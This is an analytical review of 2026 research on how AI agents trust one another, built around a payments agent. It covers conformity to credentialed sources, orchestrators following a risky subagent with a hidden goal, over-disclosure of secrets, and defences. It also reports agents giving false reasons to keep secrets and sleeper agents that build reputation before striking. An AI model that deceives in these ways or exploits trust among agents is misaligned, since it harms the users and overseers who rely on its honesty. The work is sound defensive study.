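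This effect would be harmful in a payments agent. Suppose several verified agents endorse request (b), the transfer of $50,000 to a supplier's new account, and an unverified newcomer warns that the supplier's letter is forged. If the same effect held, the warning would make the agent more likely to pay. A human clerk might have the same problem. Conformity was 17.4% when a wrong majority consisted of AI assistants, and adding one correct human raised it to 20.0%.

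These percentages may not apply to a current payments agent. The models tested come from the older Llama 3, Gemma 2 and 3, and Qwen2.5 families, and they had to reply with a letter and no explanation. Asking them to reason first halved conformity to an unlabelled majority, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and removed most of the group effects. The researchers tested the credential only without reasoning, so reasoning might reduce its effect too.

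The majority was also wrong in every trial, so the experiment couldn't show whether a credential might help models accept correct answers to questions they couldn't solve alone. It does show that an unverified claim about safety can make a model abandon a correct answer.

### Whose advice an orchestrator follows

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies more capable agents that have real tools and are allowed to reason. Its benchmark, TrustFork, tests an orchestrator that must complete a computer task through four subagents. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so it must decide which subagents to consult, whose advice to take and which of them may act. Unlike the payments agent, which receives requests it didn't ask for, the orchestrator asks for this advice, but both must decide whom to trust enough to act on what they say.

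One subagent has a hidden goal that makes its advice risky, and the other three try to serve the user. In one scenario, the user wants to free disk space with a cleaning program that would delete far too much. Each subagent has a label, which may give its model name, its price tier, or whether it comes from the orchestrator's model family. Some tasks hide these labels from the orchestrator, and others falsify them.

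The benchmark has 1,890 tasks, 63 for each of 30 scenarios. Mao and colleagues ran them on 16 systems, each pairing an orchestrating model with one of three harnesses (the software that connects the model to its subagents). Of 30,240 attempts, 27,826 were valid. A language model judged the results, and on the main measure it agreed with human experts in 92.7% of a sample of 96 runs.

That measure is how often the orchestrator still followed the risky subagent, or let it act, after another subagent had contradicted it. The average across the 16 systems was 72.0%, with a range of 48.0% to 100.0%. These rates include only runs in which a contradiction arrived, so the average is not the share of all runs that went wrong. It also gives every system equal weight, regardless of how many such runs each had.

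The number of contradicted runs may be quite small. Mao and colleagues also list 760 runs in which a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction, less than 3% of the total. If these are the same runs counted in the 72.0%, that figure is based on roughly 1,000 contradicted runs, an average of about 66 per system. That is enough to show that the failure is common, but not to rank the models.

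Two other figures cover only the eight systems that used the OpenCode harness, in tasks where the orchestrator had to consult all four subagents and one of them recommended something dangerous. A safer answer was available in 84.0% of these tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

Following bad advice didn't always lead to harm. When the orchestrator adopted an unsafe recommendation, its subagents carried out the dangerous action in 42.6% of tasks, compared with 12.2% when it didn't. This may partly explain why Kimi-K3 caused less final harm than any other model under OpenCode, even though it followed contradicted advice in 92.0% of cases. A company that measured only final harm would therefore overrate the model's judgement.

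### How much of this comes from the labels

False family labels seem to have had a very large effect. The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks with true labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. The share of tasks in which the risky response determined the final action rose much less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. Swapping two models' names raised the share in which the risky subagent received work from 64.2% to 79.1%.

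Mao and colleagues attribute such changes to the label alone, which their design doesn't justify. Each scenario has 63 tasks, exactly enough for one task per combination of seven ways of showing identities, three hidden goals and three rules about how many subagents to consult (7 × 3 × 3). But the benchmark also has four pools of subagents, and testing every combination with every pool would take 252 tasks per scenario, so the design confounds labels with pools.

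In one of their examples, the pool with true family labels contains one subagent from the orchestrator's family and three from other families. The pool with false labels contains four copies of a model from the orchestrator's family, all presented as outsiders. A different result could therefore come from the change in labels or the change in subagents. Finding the same effect across systems doesn't show which change caused it, because every system had the same pairing of tasks and pools.

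The labels probably matter. In pools that mixed model families, the subagent from the orchestrator's own family received about 20 percentage points more of the work than an even split. But a threefold increase is not a reliable estimate of the effect of a false label alone.

The benchmark's results also differ from the conformity study's on corrections from outsiders. When a subagent from the orchestrator's own family contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator still preferred that advice in 24.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% when the correction came from another family. Soffer and colleagues found that a correct outsider could make matters worse. Outsiders may have done better in TrustFork because its subagents could present evidence, whereas participants in the conformity study gave only an answer letter. The orchestrators were also newer models that could reason before deciding. Differences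 between the pools could also explain some of the discrepancy.

### Hiding identities, proving them or checking first

Mao and colleagues tried three defences with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3. One replaced the labels with neutral letters, another kept the labels and attested that they were genuine, and the third required a check before any subagent changed the files. The table gives final harm scores from 0 to 100, where higher is worse.

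| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide identities | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Attest identities | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Mao and colleagues favour hiding subagents' identities as a defence, which improved 20 of 24 scores (eight measures in each of three harnesses). The clearest benefit was that the orchestrator noticed more risks. Its score for missing them fell by 6 to 9 points in every harness. This may be because an orchestrator with no brand to go by has to examine more closely what each subagent says.

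But final harm fell in only one harness and rose slightly in the other two. The score closest to the paper's argument, for giving a subagent authority that the evidence didn't support, barely moved, going from 4.7 to 4.6 under OpenCode. Anonymity seems to have made the orchestrator more alert without making the final result reliably safer.

Attestation raised final harm in all three harnesses, though by only 0.2 points in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues explain that attestation leaves the misleading cue in place and makes it more credible. The risky subagent is the model its label names, but the danger comes from its private instructions, which the label doesn't describe.

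Under Pi, attestation improved six of the eight scores, including the one for missed risks. Overall, the evidence shows that attestation can fail to help when the danger isn't impersonation. But the results are mixed and involve only one orchestrator, so they don't justify concluding that proving identities generally makes agents less safe.

The compulsory check improved six of the eight scores under OpenCode but made six worse under OpenClaw. OpenClaw delivered a safer answer to the orchestrator in only 20.0% of tasks, compared with 65.6% for OpenCode, so the orchestrator often had no better evidence to find when it checked. Under OpenCode, the check also raised the average task time from 153 seconds to 341, while hiding identities raised it to 270.

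An organisation can verify requesters' identities and still hide them from the model. Ordinary software could check the requester's signature and permissions, then pass the request to the model without the requester's name. The model would lose any useful information in the name, but it would have to judge the request on its content. TrustFork tested hiding identities, but not verifying them first.

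### Learning from a partner's record

The studies so far use labels that give little or no evidence of whether the source is right. A record of past successes, however, can be evidence. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested whether models give such evidence the right weight.

They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row. It might delegate a job, pay for a test, help the partner or pay for a backup. The prompt states how the partner's performance works and what each action and mistake costs. The researchers could therefore calculate the expected total cost of every choice:

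expected cost = cost now + expected cost of the remaining decisions, if the model makes them as well as possible.

The best choice has the lowest total. Counting later decisions matters because an agent learns how good a partner is by delegating to it, but not by doing the job itself or buying a guaranteed backup. Likewise, a payments agent that never lets a newcomer's small request through will learn little about the newcomer.

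Another 36 pairs of cases kept the earlier actions the same and changed the partner's record, or the process that produced it. The model should have changed its decision in 31 of the pairs and kept it in the other five.

| Model | All three decisions best (%) | Both cases in a pair best (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5 | 97.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8 | 94.4 |
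| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5 | 80.6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol relied on partners when, and only when, the record and the costs justified it. This is the best evidence here that a language model can give a record the right weight.

Several other models responded to the evidence but sometimes made the wrong choice. Claude Sonnet 5 changed or kept its decision as expected in all 36 pairs, but made the best choice in both cases in only 86.1% of them. In one scenario, the basic contract was best after the partner succeeded, and a contract that paid for performance was best after the partner failed. Gemini and Sonnet correctly chose more protection after a failure than after a success, but too much in both cases. They chose the performance contract after a success and a still more protective guarantee after a failure.

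Models also bought tests they didn't need. Six of the seven bought a test that cost 0.30 but lowered the expected cost of later decisions by only 0.046. Across the 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test, Sonnet tested in 29 and Gemini in 26. The seven models together ran 108 unnecessary tests, including 61 where no result could have improved a later decision.

Language models often check too much when they see costs and odds in plain numbers, but often give way too easily when they see badges and confident colleagues. Because their level of trust varies with what they are shown, a designer can't fix both problems simply by turning it down.

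Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities implied by the evidence in 24 of the scenarios, so the models did not have to work out how reliable the partner was. This removed some errors but introduced others. So a payments agent with a perfectly accurate score for the procurement agent could still make a poor decision about the 50,000 dollars.

The scenarios are also easier than a real request in one respect, because they give the model the rules that determine whether its partner succeeds. Nobody tries to deceive it about those rules, as a patient fraudster would.

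### Source names, message roles and trust games

A familiar name can affect a model even when nobody offers it as a credential. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have latent preferences for some sources over others, and that these preferences influence what they write. Such a preference could be useful if it favoured accurate sources, but it would be a poor basis for approving payments, because a fraudster can use a well-known name and an honest small supplier may not have one.

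The evidence doesn't justify assuming that language models generally favour either humans or other AI systems. Chu and Huang cite an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which models, like people, trusted the same content more when it was labelled as human-written. But Soffer and colleagues found that models more readily followed a wrong majority when it consisted of AI assistants than when it consisted of humans. Both findings can be true, because judging a text and giving in to a group are different tasks.

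The role in which a model receives text, such as a user's message, a tool result or the model's own earlier output, can also matter. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and Chiang, 2026), models correct others' mistakes but not their own. An agent might therefore catch a wrong account number in a supplier's message but miss the same number in its own earlier notes.

As Soffer and colleagues point out, published rules from OpenAI and Anthropic direct models to treat the output of tools and subagents as information. The rules don't specify how much weight a model should give another agent's answer when the two disagree. The A2A protocol gives a message the role "user" even when an agent sent it, so a developer who copies that role into the model's record could make a stranger's request look like an instruction from the agent's own principal.

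In the first version of the malware study, documents that reached the model through a search tool were more effective than direct requests, but in the revision they were less effective. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that text from a tool carries extra authority because it looks like data from a machine. A tool result can also contain anything its source contains, including a forged letter.

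The trust game is another common way to measure trust. One player receives some money and may send part of it to a partner. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to give back. Researchers usually treat the amount sent as a measure of the first player's trust. Chu and Huang cite Xie and colleagues, who used such games to compare language models with people and found that the models' behaviour depended on who the partner was.

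The amount a player sends is a poor measure here. If the experimenter triples the money, a player who cares only about expected profit should send everything when the partner will return more than a third of what it receives on average, and nothing when it will return less. The experimenter can't tell from the amount whether a player who sends 6 dollars out of 10 is cautious, generous or imitating the human players described in its training text. A model that sends 8 dollars to every partner also looks very trusting, even though it doesn't distinguish between them.

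The game also leaves out entitlement, so a model could do very well in it and still pay an honest agent that lacks permission.

### More compliance or better discrimination

Most of these cues make models readier to follow a source, but few of the experiments can show whether that makes their decisions better.

| Cue | Observed change | Could the study show better discrimination? |
|---|---|---|
| The request comes from a peer agent | More models carry out a harmful instruction, though the wording and the agent's job change too | No, every instruction is harmful |
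| The source belongs to the model's own group | More agreement with wrong answers | No, the majority is always wrong |
| The source has a safety credential | A larger increase in agreement with wrong answers | No, for the same reason |
| False family or model labels | The risky subagent gets more work and more influence | Partly, since safer advice is available, but the pools of subagents also change |
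| Proof that the labels are genuine | More final harm, with mixed effects on other scores | Partly, with only one orchestrator |
| A record of past performance, with odds and costs stated | Reliance usually changes in the right direction | Yes |

The earlier study of signed claims can also answer the question, because it included both true and false claims. It found that signatures increased action on both by about the same amount. The evidence that agents can better tell true claims from false ones therefore comes entirely from performance records in a setting with known rules, not from identity labels.

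In the conformity experiment, the identity label had no connection with who was right, so the best response was to ignore it. In ordinary business, a label may still give a model useful information. If 99% of requests from verified agents are sound and 90% of requests from unverified agents are, the odds that a request is sound are 99 to 1 for a verified requester and 9 to 1 for an unverified one, which makes them 11 times as high for the verified requester. If both groups send equally sound requests, the label should make no difference.

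A fair test would give models both sound and unsound requests and vary how strongly the requester's identity label predicts soundness, keeping everything else the same. It could then measure whether a model responds more to an informative label than to an uninformative one, and whether it stops relying on the label when the request itself contains a warning sign, such as a new bank account. A payments agent that passed this test would have a reason to consider the label.

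## The experiment behind the trust-vulnerability paradox

Labels and records affect a receiving agent only if the agent responds to them. Xu and colleagues instead set the receiver's trust directly and counted how often the receiver disclosed too much. They concluded that the trust that helps agents cooperate also increases what can leak or be misused, and called this the trust-vulnerability paradox. Nipu and colleagues treat the paradox as established and base their permission-control scheme on it. But Xu and colleagues' experiment gives no evidence that trust helped the agents cooperate, and its design caused part of the rise in leaks.

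### A custodian and a seeker

Each trial is a conversation between two language-model agents. The receiving agent, called the custodian, holds something sensitive, and the requesting agent, called the seeker, asks for help with a task. Neither can use tools or the internet, no person takes part, and the researchers clear the agents' memory before every run.

Six of the 19 scenarios are set in a company, seven on a deep-sea expedition and six in a colony on Mars. Most involve a single secret, such as a password. In one, a gold warehouse is on fire, the manager can't move all the gold alone, and an employee asks for the code to get in. In another, a submersible's driver asks the chief archaeologist for the code to a sunken ship's hatch.

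The custodian's trust in the seeker, τ, is 0.1 (low), 0.5 (default) or 0.9 (high). Xu and colleagues ran DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT and Llama-3-8B in AgentScope, a framework for connecting agents, and also ran DeepSeek in two other frameworks, AutoGen and LangGraph. These six combinations of model and framework give 6 × 19 × 3 = 342 cells in the detailed results. The 1,488 conversations average about four per cell, so one conversation can change a typical cell's result by about a quarter.

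### The least a task needs

Xu and colleagues explain their standard with a payroll request. A project manager's agent asks for a team's personnel costs to plan next quarter's budget. The custodian has everyone's name, job title, pay, performance rating and home address, but the agent needs only the team's total pay. That total is the minimum necessary information, meaning the least that lets the requester complete its task. The minimum is A = g(Σ), where Σ is the sensitive data and g, in this case, adds up the salaries.

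They predicted that a custodian with low trust would give only the total, for example 50,000 dollars a month. With default trust it would add averages, such as 8,000 dollars for senior engineers and 6,000 for mid-level ones, and with high trust it would list names and salaries. Payroll isn't among the experiment's 19 scenarios, so no model disclosed such a list.

The minimum can be hard to identify even in this simple case. If the team has only one senior engineer, the average for senior engineers is that person's salary. A requester could also work out a new colleague's salary by asking for the total before and after they join and subtracting.

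Xu and colleagues measure only excess disclosure, which a custodian can avoid by refusing every request. A good standard must also require the custodian to disclose enough. *MNC* (2026), a design for private communication between agents, includes a validator that rejects a message if it omits information the task requires or exposes a forbidden field.

### Over-exposure and authorization drift

Their main measure is the over-exposure rate. For a scenario S and trust level τ, it is

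OER(S, τ) = conversations whose final output exceeds the minimum / all conversations.

The definition above counts disclosures without weighing the harm they do. In one scenario, a client at dinner tries to learn how many people a gold company employs, the code to its warehouse, whether it can pay next month's salaries and whether it faces bankruptcy. Revealing that the company has 100 employees counts as much as revealing the code, although an estimate of expected loss would treat the two very differently.

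Xu and colleagues also describe a strict version in which the minimum is empty, so sharing any sensitive item counts as over-exposure even if the task requires it. Under that version, the manager who shares the code during the fire has over-disclosed, although refusing could bankrupt the company.

The rate covers only final outputs, so it may miss secrets revealed earlier in a conversation. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, found privacy violations in messages between agents in 68.8% of cases and in final outputs in 27.2%.

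Authorization drift is the variance of the over-exposure rate across the three trust levels. DeepSeek's rates in AgentScope were 0.12, 0.42 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.347, so its drift is

[(0.12 − 0.347)² + (0.42 − 0.347)² + (0.50 − 0.347)²] / 3 = 0.0268.

This formula doesn't measure authorization, despite its name. It also ignores direction, so a custodian whose rate fell from 0.50 to 0.42 to 0.12 as trust rose would have the same drift as one whose rate rose from 0.12 to 0.42 to 0.50. Xu and colleagues claim that drift increases with trust, but it can't, because it is a single number calculated from all three trust levels.

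### More trust or less distrust

The table gives the over-exposure rate for each combination, averaged over scenarios.

| Model and framework | Low trust | Default trust | High trust | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, AgentScope | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.0243 |
| DeepSeek, AgentScope | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.0268 |
| Qwen, AgentScope | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.0310 |
| Llama-3-8B, AgentScope | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.0783 |
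| DeepSeek, AutoGen | 0.379 | 0.550 | 0.557 | 0.0068 |
| DeepSeek, LangGraph | 0.261 | 0.462 | 0.468 | 0.0093 (published as 0.0296) |

The average rises with trust in every row. If the researchers spread the conversations evenly, each average comes from about 83 conversations, and a rise from 0.12 to 0.50 is too large to be chance. The differences between models are less certain. At high trust, the gap between GPT and DeepSeek is only slightly more than one standard error, assuming the conversations are independent.

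Most of the increase usually came between low and default trust. GPT's rate rose by 0.29 from low to default and by only 0.07 from default to high. For DeepSeek in AutoGen and LangGraph, the step from default to high trust added less than 0.01. In these cases, the experiment mainly shows that a custodian becomes more guarded when it distrusts the seeker. Llama is the clear exception, since most of its increase came between default and high trust.

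The framework also made a large difference. At low trust, DeepSeek over-disclosed about three times as often in AutoGen as in AgentScope. Xu and colleagues call LangGraph the framework most sensitive to trust, citing a drift of 0.0296, but its drift is 0.0093 when calculated from the rates they report. By those rates, AgentScope is the most sensitive.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) gives independent evidence that the framework affects disclosure rates. With the same model, Qwen3-32B, and the same arrangement of agents, LangGraph and AutoGen produced different rates. LangGraph kept earlier information in a shared record that later agents could read, while AutoGen sometimes failed to pass it on. A company therefore can't assume that a model's disclosure rate in one framework will hold in another.

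Within individual scenarios, exposure often did not rise with trust. GPT disclosed nothing at any trust level in at least six of the 19 scenarios. In one scenario, the agents play a murder-mystery game while the seeker secretly wants the real warehouse code, and DeepSeek in AgentScope over-disclosed at every trust level. The custodian is also supposed to reveal a fictional code in that game, so a scorer that confused the two codes would produce the same result.

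In AutoGen, when an employee falsely claimed that the boss had ordered a new code, DeepSeek's rate fell from 0.8 at low trust to 0.4 at default and high trust. With so few conversations per cell, some of these exceptions may be due to chance, but so may some of the increases.

### What the trust setting changes

Xu and colleagues call τ the custodian's internal state, but it affects disclosure through two functions they chose in advance. One sets how strict the disclosure gate is, including how readily the custodian refuses or asks for verification. The other sets how much detail the answer includes, such as whether it adds facts about individuals. If higher trust loosens the gate and adds detail, the increase in disclosure is partly a result of how these functions were set.

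It is unclear how large that part is, because the paper gives no formula for either function and leaves recording their effects to future work. In the published prompts, the visible change is a statement that the custodian either doesn't trust the seeker at all or trusts him very much. The prompts have no wording for the middle setting, so 0.5 may mean only that the prompt didn't mention trust. Nothing in the paper connects τ = 0.9 to a requester whose requests are sound 90% of the time.

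A single sentence in a prompt can have a very large effect. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), agents assigned work for employees, two of whom had private reasons to avoid the same colleague. Without a confidentiality instruction, 71% of the agents on open-weight models revealed this preference. A general instruction reduced the figure to 29%, and a strong, specific one reduced it to 1%. Telling a custodian that it trusts someone very much may work similarly, as permission to share.

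Counting disclosures would also have missed much of what went wrong in that experiment, because an agent that kept the secret by lying would have had a perfect over-exposure score. With the general instruction, 135 of the 140 agents tried to avoid the colleague, and 107 of these gave false or misleading reasons.

*The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) used a cleaner design to test how the description of a recipient affects disclosure. It kept the data and privacy policy the same and changed one sentence about who would receive the answer. Some conditions also changed the format. Four older models leaked personal data in 83.3% of plain-text replies to a human and 94.8% of those to an AI agent. The difference nearly disappeared in JSON, a structured data format, where the figures were 82.6% and 83.1%.

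The effect may not be specific to agents. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, describing the recipient as a human software engineer also increased leakage, and the researchers could not confirm the effect on Llama 3.3 70B. Still, the study shows that a description of the requester can change what a model discloses even when no software gate changes. It tested the effect of the kind of recipient, not of how much the model trusted it.

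Xu and colleagues could have separated the effect of stated trust from the effect of the gate by testing a trusting sentence with a strict gate and a distrusting sentence with a loose one. If the model still disclosed more with the trusting sentence when the gate was the same, it would be responding to the stated trust.

Some of the prompts also give a reason for the trust. In one Mars scenario, the low-trust prompt describes the medical officer as having abused medical supplies before, while the high-trust prompt describes him as very responsible. The second description gives the custodian good reason to open the supply store more readily. But the seeker's instructions are the same at every trust level, so the custodian's trust is unrelated to how the seeker will behave. The experiment therefore can't show whether trust helps a custodian tell good requests from bad ones.

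### The missing measure of success

The result is a paradox only if trust also brings a benefit. Xu and colleagues claim that higher trust increased task success, and report that Llama improved from "≈ 0.22/0.05" without trust or with low trust to 0.71 with high trust. These figures are the same as Llama's over-exposure rates. The chart they cite for success plots over-exposure, and they define no separate measure of success.

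The experiment gives no evidence of how many more tasks the agents completed because of trust, or whether they could have completed them with less disclosure. Disclosure itself could be counted as success, since the seeker in these scenarios usually wanted a password and sometimes needed it, but then the claimed trade-off would count the same event as both a benefit and a harm.

Studies that measure task success and disclosure separately suggest that much of the disclosure isn't necessary. *ArguShield* (2026) tested agents that often include optional personal details when they call tools. Without protection, the agents succeeded at 96% of tasks, but their unauthorized disclosure rate was 84% on standard tasks and 76% on high-risk ones. A filter that blocked unnecessary details or asked the user about them reduced those rates to 9% and 6%, while success was 97%. These results assume that the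 user approves every disclosure the filter asks about, so agents might complete fewer tasks with real users.

That study shows why a payments agent's designer shouldn't accept leaks as a necessary part of cooperation, although it didn't vary trust. If a supplier's agent needs to know whether an invoice has been paid, the payments agent can answer yes or no without sending the company's bank statement, however much it trusts the supplier.

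### Mostly honest requesters

The seeker has a hidden or dishonest aim in only seven or eight of the 19 scenarios, depending on how you classify the client who tries to extract secrets over dinner. In the others, colleagues want help with a repair, a rescue or a piece of research. The study therefore measures excess disclosure more than successful attacks. Telling an honest colleague a password may break a rule without causing any loss, but a thief could use the password to empty the warehouse.

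Over-exposure was 0.41 for urgent or unexpected requests and 0.20 for impersonation attacks. Xu and colleagues infer that trust is most dangerous in benign collaboration, because obvious signs of an attack make models more careful. But only two scenarios involve a false order from a superior, and a capable attacker would try to look like a colleague with an urgent problem.

The over-exposure rate also combines different kinds of mistake. In one scenario, the seeker falsely reports a fault in the Mars colony's filtration device, and the custodian has no secret to reveal. Qwen's rate was 0.80 at default and high trust, presumably because it accepted the false report as true. In other scenarios, the seeker asks for permission to fly a repair drone or explore for minerals. A company can't tell from these results whether trust makes its payments agent more likely to leak data, accept a false account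 number or send money.

### Splitting the secret or adding a guardian

Xu and colleagues tested two defences in AgentScope. One splits a secret among several custodians, so that a requester needs a minimum number of pieces to rebuild it. The other adds a guardian agent, which checks each proposed answer and either allows, reduces or refuses it, or asks for verification. The table gives the over-exposure rates.

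| Model and defence | Low trust | Default trust | High trust | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, none | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.0268 |
| DeepSeek, split secret | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.0055 |
| DeepSeek, guardian | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.0165 |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.0783 |
| Llama-3-8B, split secret | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.0091 |
| Llama-3-8B, guardian | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.0128 |

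Both defences roughly halved Llama's exposure at high trust. Splitting the secret reduced DeepSeek's exposure from 0.50 to 0.39, but this result is less convincing. The difference is only about one and a half standard errors, assuming equal numbers of conversations with and without the defence.

At low trust, splitting the secret raised DeepSeek's over-exposure rate from 0.12 to 0.21. Xu and colleagues explain that the custodians exchanged extra messages and metadata, which their conservative measure counted as slight exposure even though they contained no personal information. If so, some of the recorded over-exposure is harmless, but the paper doesn't show how much.

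The higher rate at low trust also makes the defence look more effective when measured by drift. Splitting the secret reduced DeepSeek's drift by 79.5%, but if its low-trust rate had stayed at 0.12, drift would have fallen by only about 53%, to 0.0126. A system that leaked in half of all conversations at every trust level would have a drift of zero. A company should therefore judge a defence by its exposure rates and use drift only as a supplementary measure.

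The guardian lowered DeepSeek's rate at every trust level, but the rate was still 0.40 when trust was high. The guardian's instructions are a general anti-fraud manual that requires at least two independent checks before any operation involving accounts, money or personal information. Under the manual, it must refuse a sensitive operation it can't verify. Tools and networking were switched off, so it had no outside source to consult. A guardian that could phone the supplier on a known number might do much better.

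Xu and colleagues recommend combining the two defences but tested each only by itself. They also claim that neither materially reduces task success, which they didn't measure.

### The lack of replications

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on 2026 models. Nipu and colleagues' simulation used no language model, so it adds no evidence about how models respond to trust.

The most similar later experiment, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), tested 18 models as customer-service agents with an incentive to deny customers what they were owed. A simulated customer started with low, medium or high trust in the agent. This trust determines how readily the customer checks the agent's claims, so trusting customers tend to catch fewer lies by design. The study also concerns belief in false claims rather than the disclosure of secrets.

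The size of the effect on current models is therefore unknown. The most trust-sensitive model in the original experiment, Llama-3-8B, is small and dates from 2024, so its jump from 0.05 to 0.71 is a poor basis for predicting how newer models would behave. Taraz and colleagues tested models from 2026, and how much those models disclosed still depended heavily on the confidentiality instruction. Newer models may well respond strongly to a statement about trust too, but testing this requires keeping the software gate fixed.

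## When trust increases exposure to attack and when it reduces it

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the seeker followed the same instructions regardless of how much the custodian trusted it. Outside a laboratory, a receiving agent usually has some reason for its trust, so the requesters it trusts should be hostile less often than others. The receiver then grants a larger share of the harmful requests that trusted requesters send, but they send fewer of them.

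People who write about a "trust paradox" may mean that trust relaxes checks, that it widens permissions, that it makes trusted agents better targets for attackers, or that it passes along chains to agents nobody has assessed. A simple model shows where each of these four arguments applies.

### A model of exposure

Exposure is the expected loss from granting harmful requests. For one request, it is

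exposure = q × a × L,

where q is the chance that a requester at this level of trust is hostile or compromised, a is the chance that the receiver grants its harmful request, and L is the loss if it does.

Suppose 1 in 20 newcomers is hostile, but only 1 in 200 agents with a good record is. The payments agent checks agents with a good record less, so it grants 60% of the harmful requests they make, compared with 10% of those from newcomers.

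| Requester | q | a | q × a | L | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | $1,000 | $5 |
| Proven agent | 0.005 | 0.6 | 0.003 | $1,000 | $3 |
| Proven agent, after attackers seek out proven agents | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 | $1,000 | $12 |
| Proven agent with a higher payment limit | 0.005 | 0.6 | 0.003 | $10,000 | $30 |

In the second row, trust reduces exposure even though the payments agent is six times as likely to grant a harmful request, because proven agents are hostile only a tenth as often. With L fixed, trust increases exposure only if acceptance grows by a larger factor than hostility falls:

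a(high)/a(low) > q(low)/q(high).

If L also changes, the left side has to be multiplied by L(high)/L(low).

The model treats every request from a hostile agent as harmful, but a patient fraudster saves the harmful request for a large payment. So q should be higher for large payments than for small ones, even when the same agent requests both.

### Trust relaxes checks

The simplest argument runs as follows:

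1. A receiving agent checks trusted requesters less.
2. Some trusted requesters are hostile or compromised.
3. The missing checks would have stopped some of their harmful requests.
4. Therefore, trust increases exposure.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because all three premises are true of the proven agents in the second row, yet trust reduces exposure there from $5 to $3. The argument also needs the break-even condition, which is a claim about numbers.

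The premises are also open to objection. The first describes a design choice, since designers can decide that trust will never remove a check. Many systems have no check to remove. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that most frameworks for connecting agents let them act on messages without any verification. These systems trust every agent by default, which is a different problem from trusting a proven agent too much.

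The second premise is almost certainly true, but it doesn't establish how many trusted requesters are hostile. Whether the third is true depends on which check is skipped. If a letter is forged, the company loses nothing by skipping a second signature check but may lose a lot by skipping the phone call to the supplier.

We can use the disclosure figures from the experiment by Xu and colleagues in the model as a rough substitute for the change in a, the success rate of hostile requests. Llama-3-8B's over-exposure rate rose about fourteenfold between low and high trust, so trusted requesters would have to be about one-fourteenth as likely to be hostile for the risk to stay the same. For DeepSeek in the AutoGen framework, the rate rose by a factor of only 1.5. The substitute is rough because the study didn't measure how often hostile requests succeeded at each trust level, and a language model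 that tells an honest requester too much may still refuse a hostile one.

### Trust widens permissions

This argument concerns L:

1. Systems give trusted agents more permissions.
2. An agent with more permissions can do more damage if it is hostile or compromised.
3. Therefore, trust increases exposure, even if the receiver checks every request as carefully as before.

In the example, a proven agent creates less exposure than a newcomer only if the loss it could cause is less than 1.67 times as large (0.005/0.003). Raising its limit from 1,000 dollars to 1,700 therefore cancels the benefit of its good record. Real proposals raise limits much further. Sharif's draft rules for agent payments let a low-level agent spend 50 dollars a day and a top-level agent 200,000, which is 4,000 times as much. If top-level agents' requests are also accepted six times as often, those agents would have to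 be 24,000 times less likely to be hostile to keep exposure equal. If 1 in 20 low-level agents is hostile, only about 2 in a million top-level agents could be.

A company might still accept the higher exposure, because large payments also bring larger benefits. But it couldn't defend the higher limit by saying the agent's record makes it safe.

The best objection to the first premise is that permissions need not depend on trust. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) assumes that an attacker may control the output of any agent's model. In its design, authority can only narrow at each step of delegation, so a hijacked agent can do no more than its task allowed, however good its record was. The design still requires trust in the software that issues and checks credentials and in the evidence of which program is running.

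The second premise fails when the extra permissions are harmless. Letting a proven agent read delivery schedules adds little to L, as does letting it make more payments within the same daily limit on the total amount.

Nipu and colleagues still tie permissions to trust but try to make the link safe. They worry about a "sleeper", an agent that cooperates until it gains dangerous permissions and may then stay agreeable while the information it supplies becomes unreliable. To catch this, they combine an agent's scores in a way that gives extra weight to the lowest. The harmonic mean, one simple version of their method, gives 0.36 for four scores of 1 and one of 0.1, whereas the ordinary average is 0.82. The agent then loses any permission that requires more than 0.36.

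They present this as a proof that their method breaks the paradox, but the proof assumes that a check has already detected the failure and lowered the relevant score. If a sleeper passes every check until its one large theft, all five scores stay high, so the method gives no protection against the fraud that most concerns the payments agent.

### Trusted agents attract attackers

Attackers can also change q by choosing whom to attack:

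1. An attacker gains more by controlling a trusted agent than an untrusted one.
2. Attackers can find out which agents are trusted.
3. Trusted agents aren't so much harder to take over that the extra difficulty cancels the gain.
4. Therefore, attackers concentrate on trusted agents, and q rises among them.

Microsoft describes a test on a network of agents, each acting for a person, in which an attacker could borrow a trusted agent's reputation to introduce a false claim. Other agents then joined in and produced convincing but fabricated evidence for it. An attacker can also build a reputation instead of borrowing one. In *DynaTrust*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to detect sleeper agents that do this.

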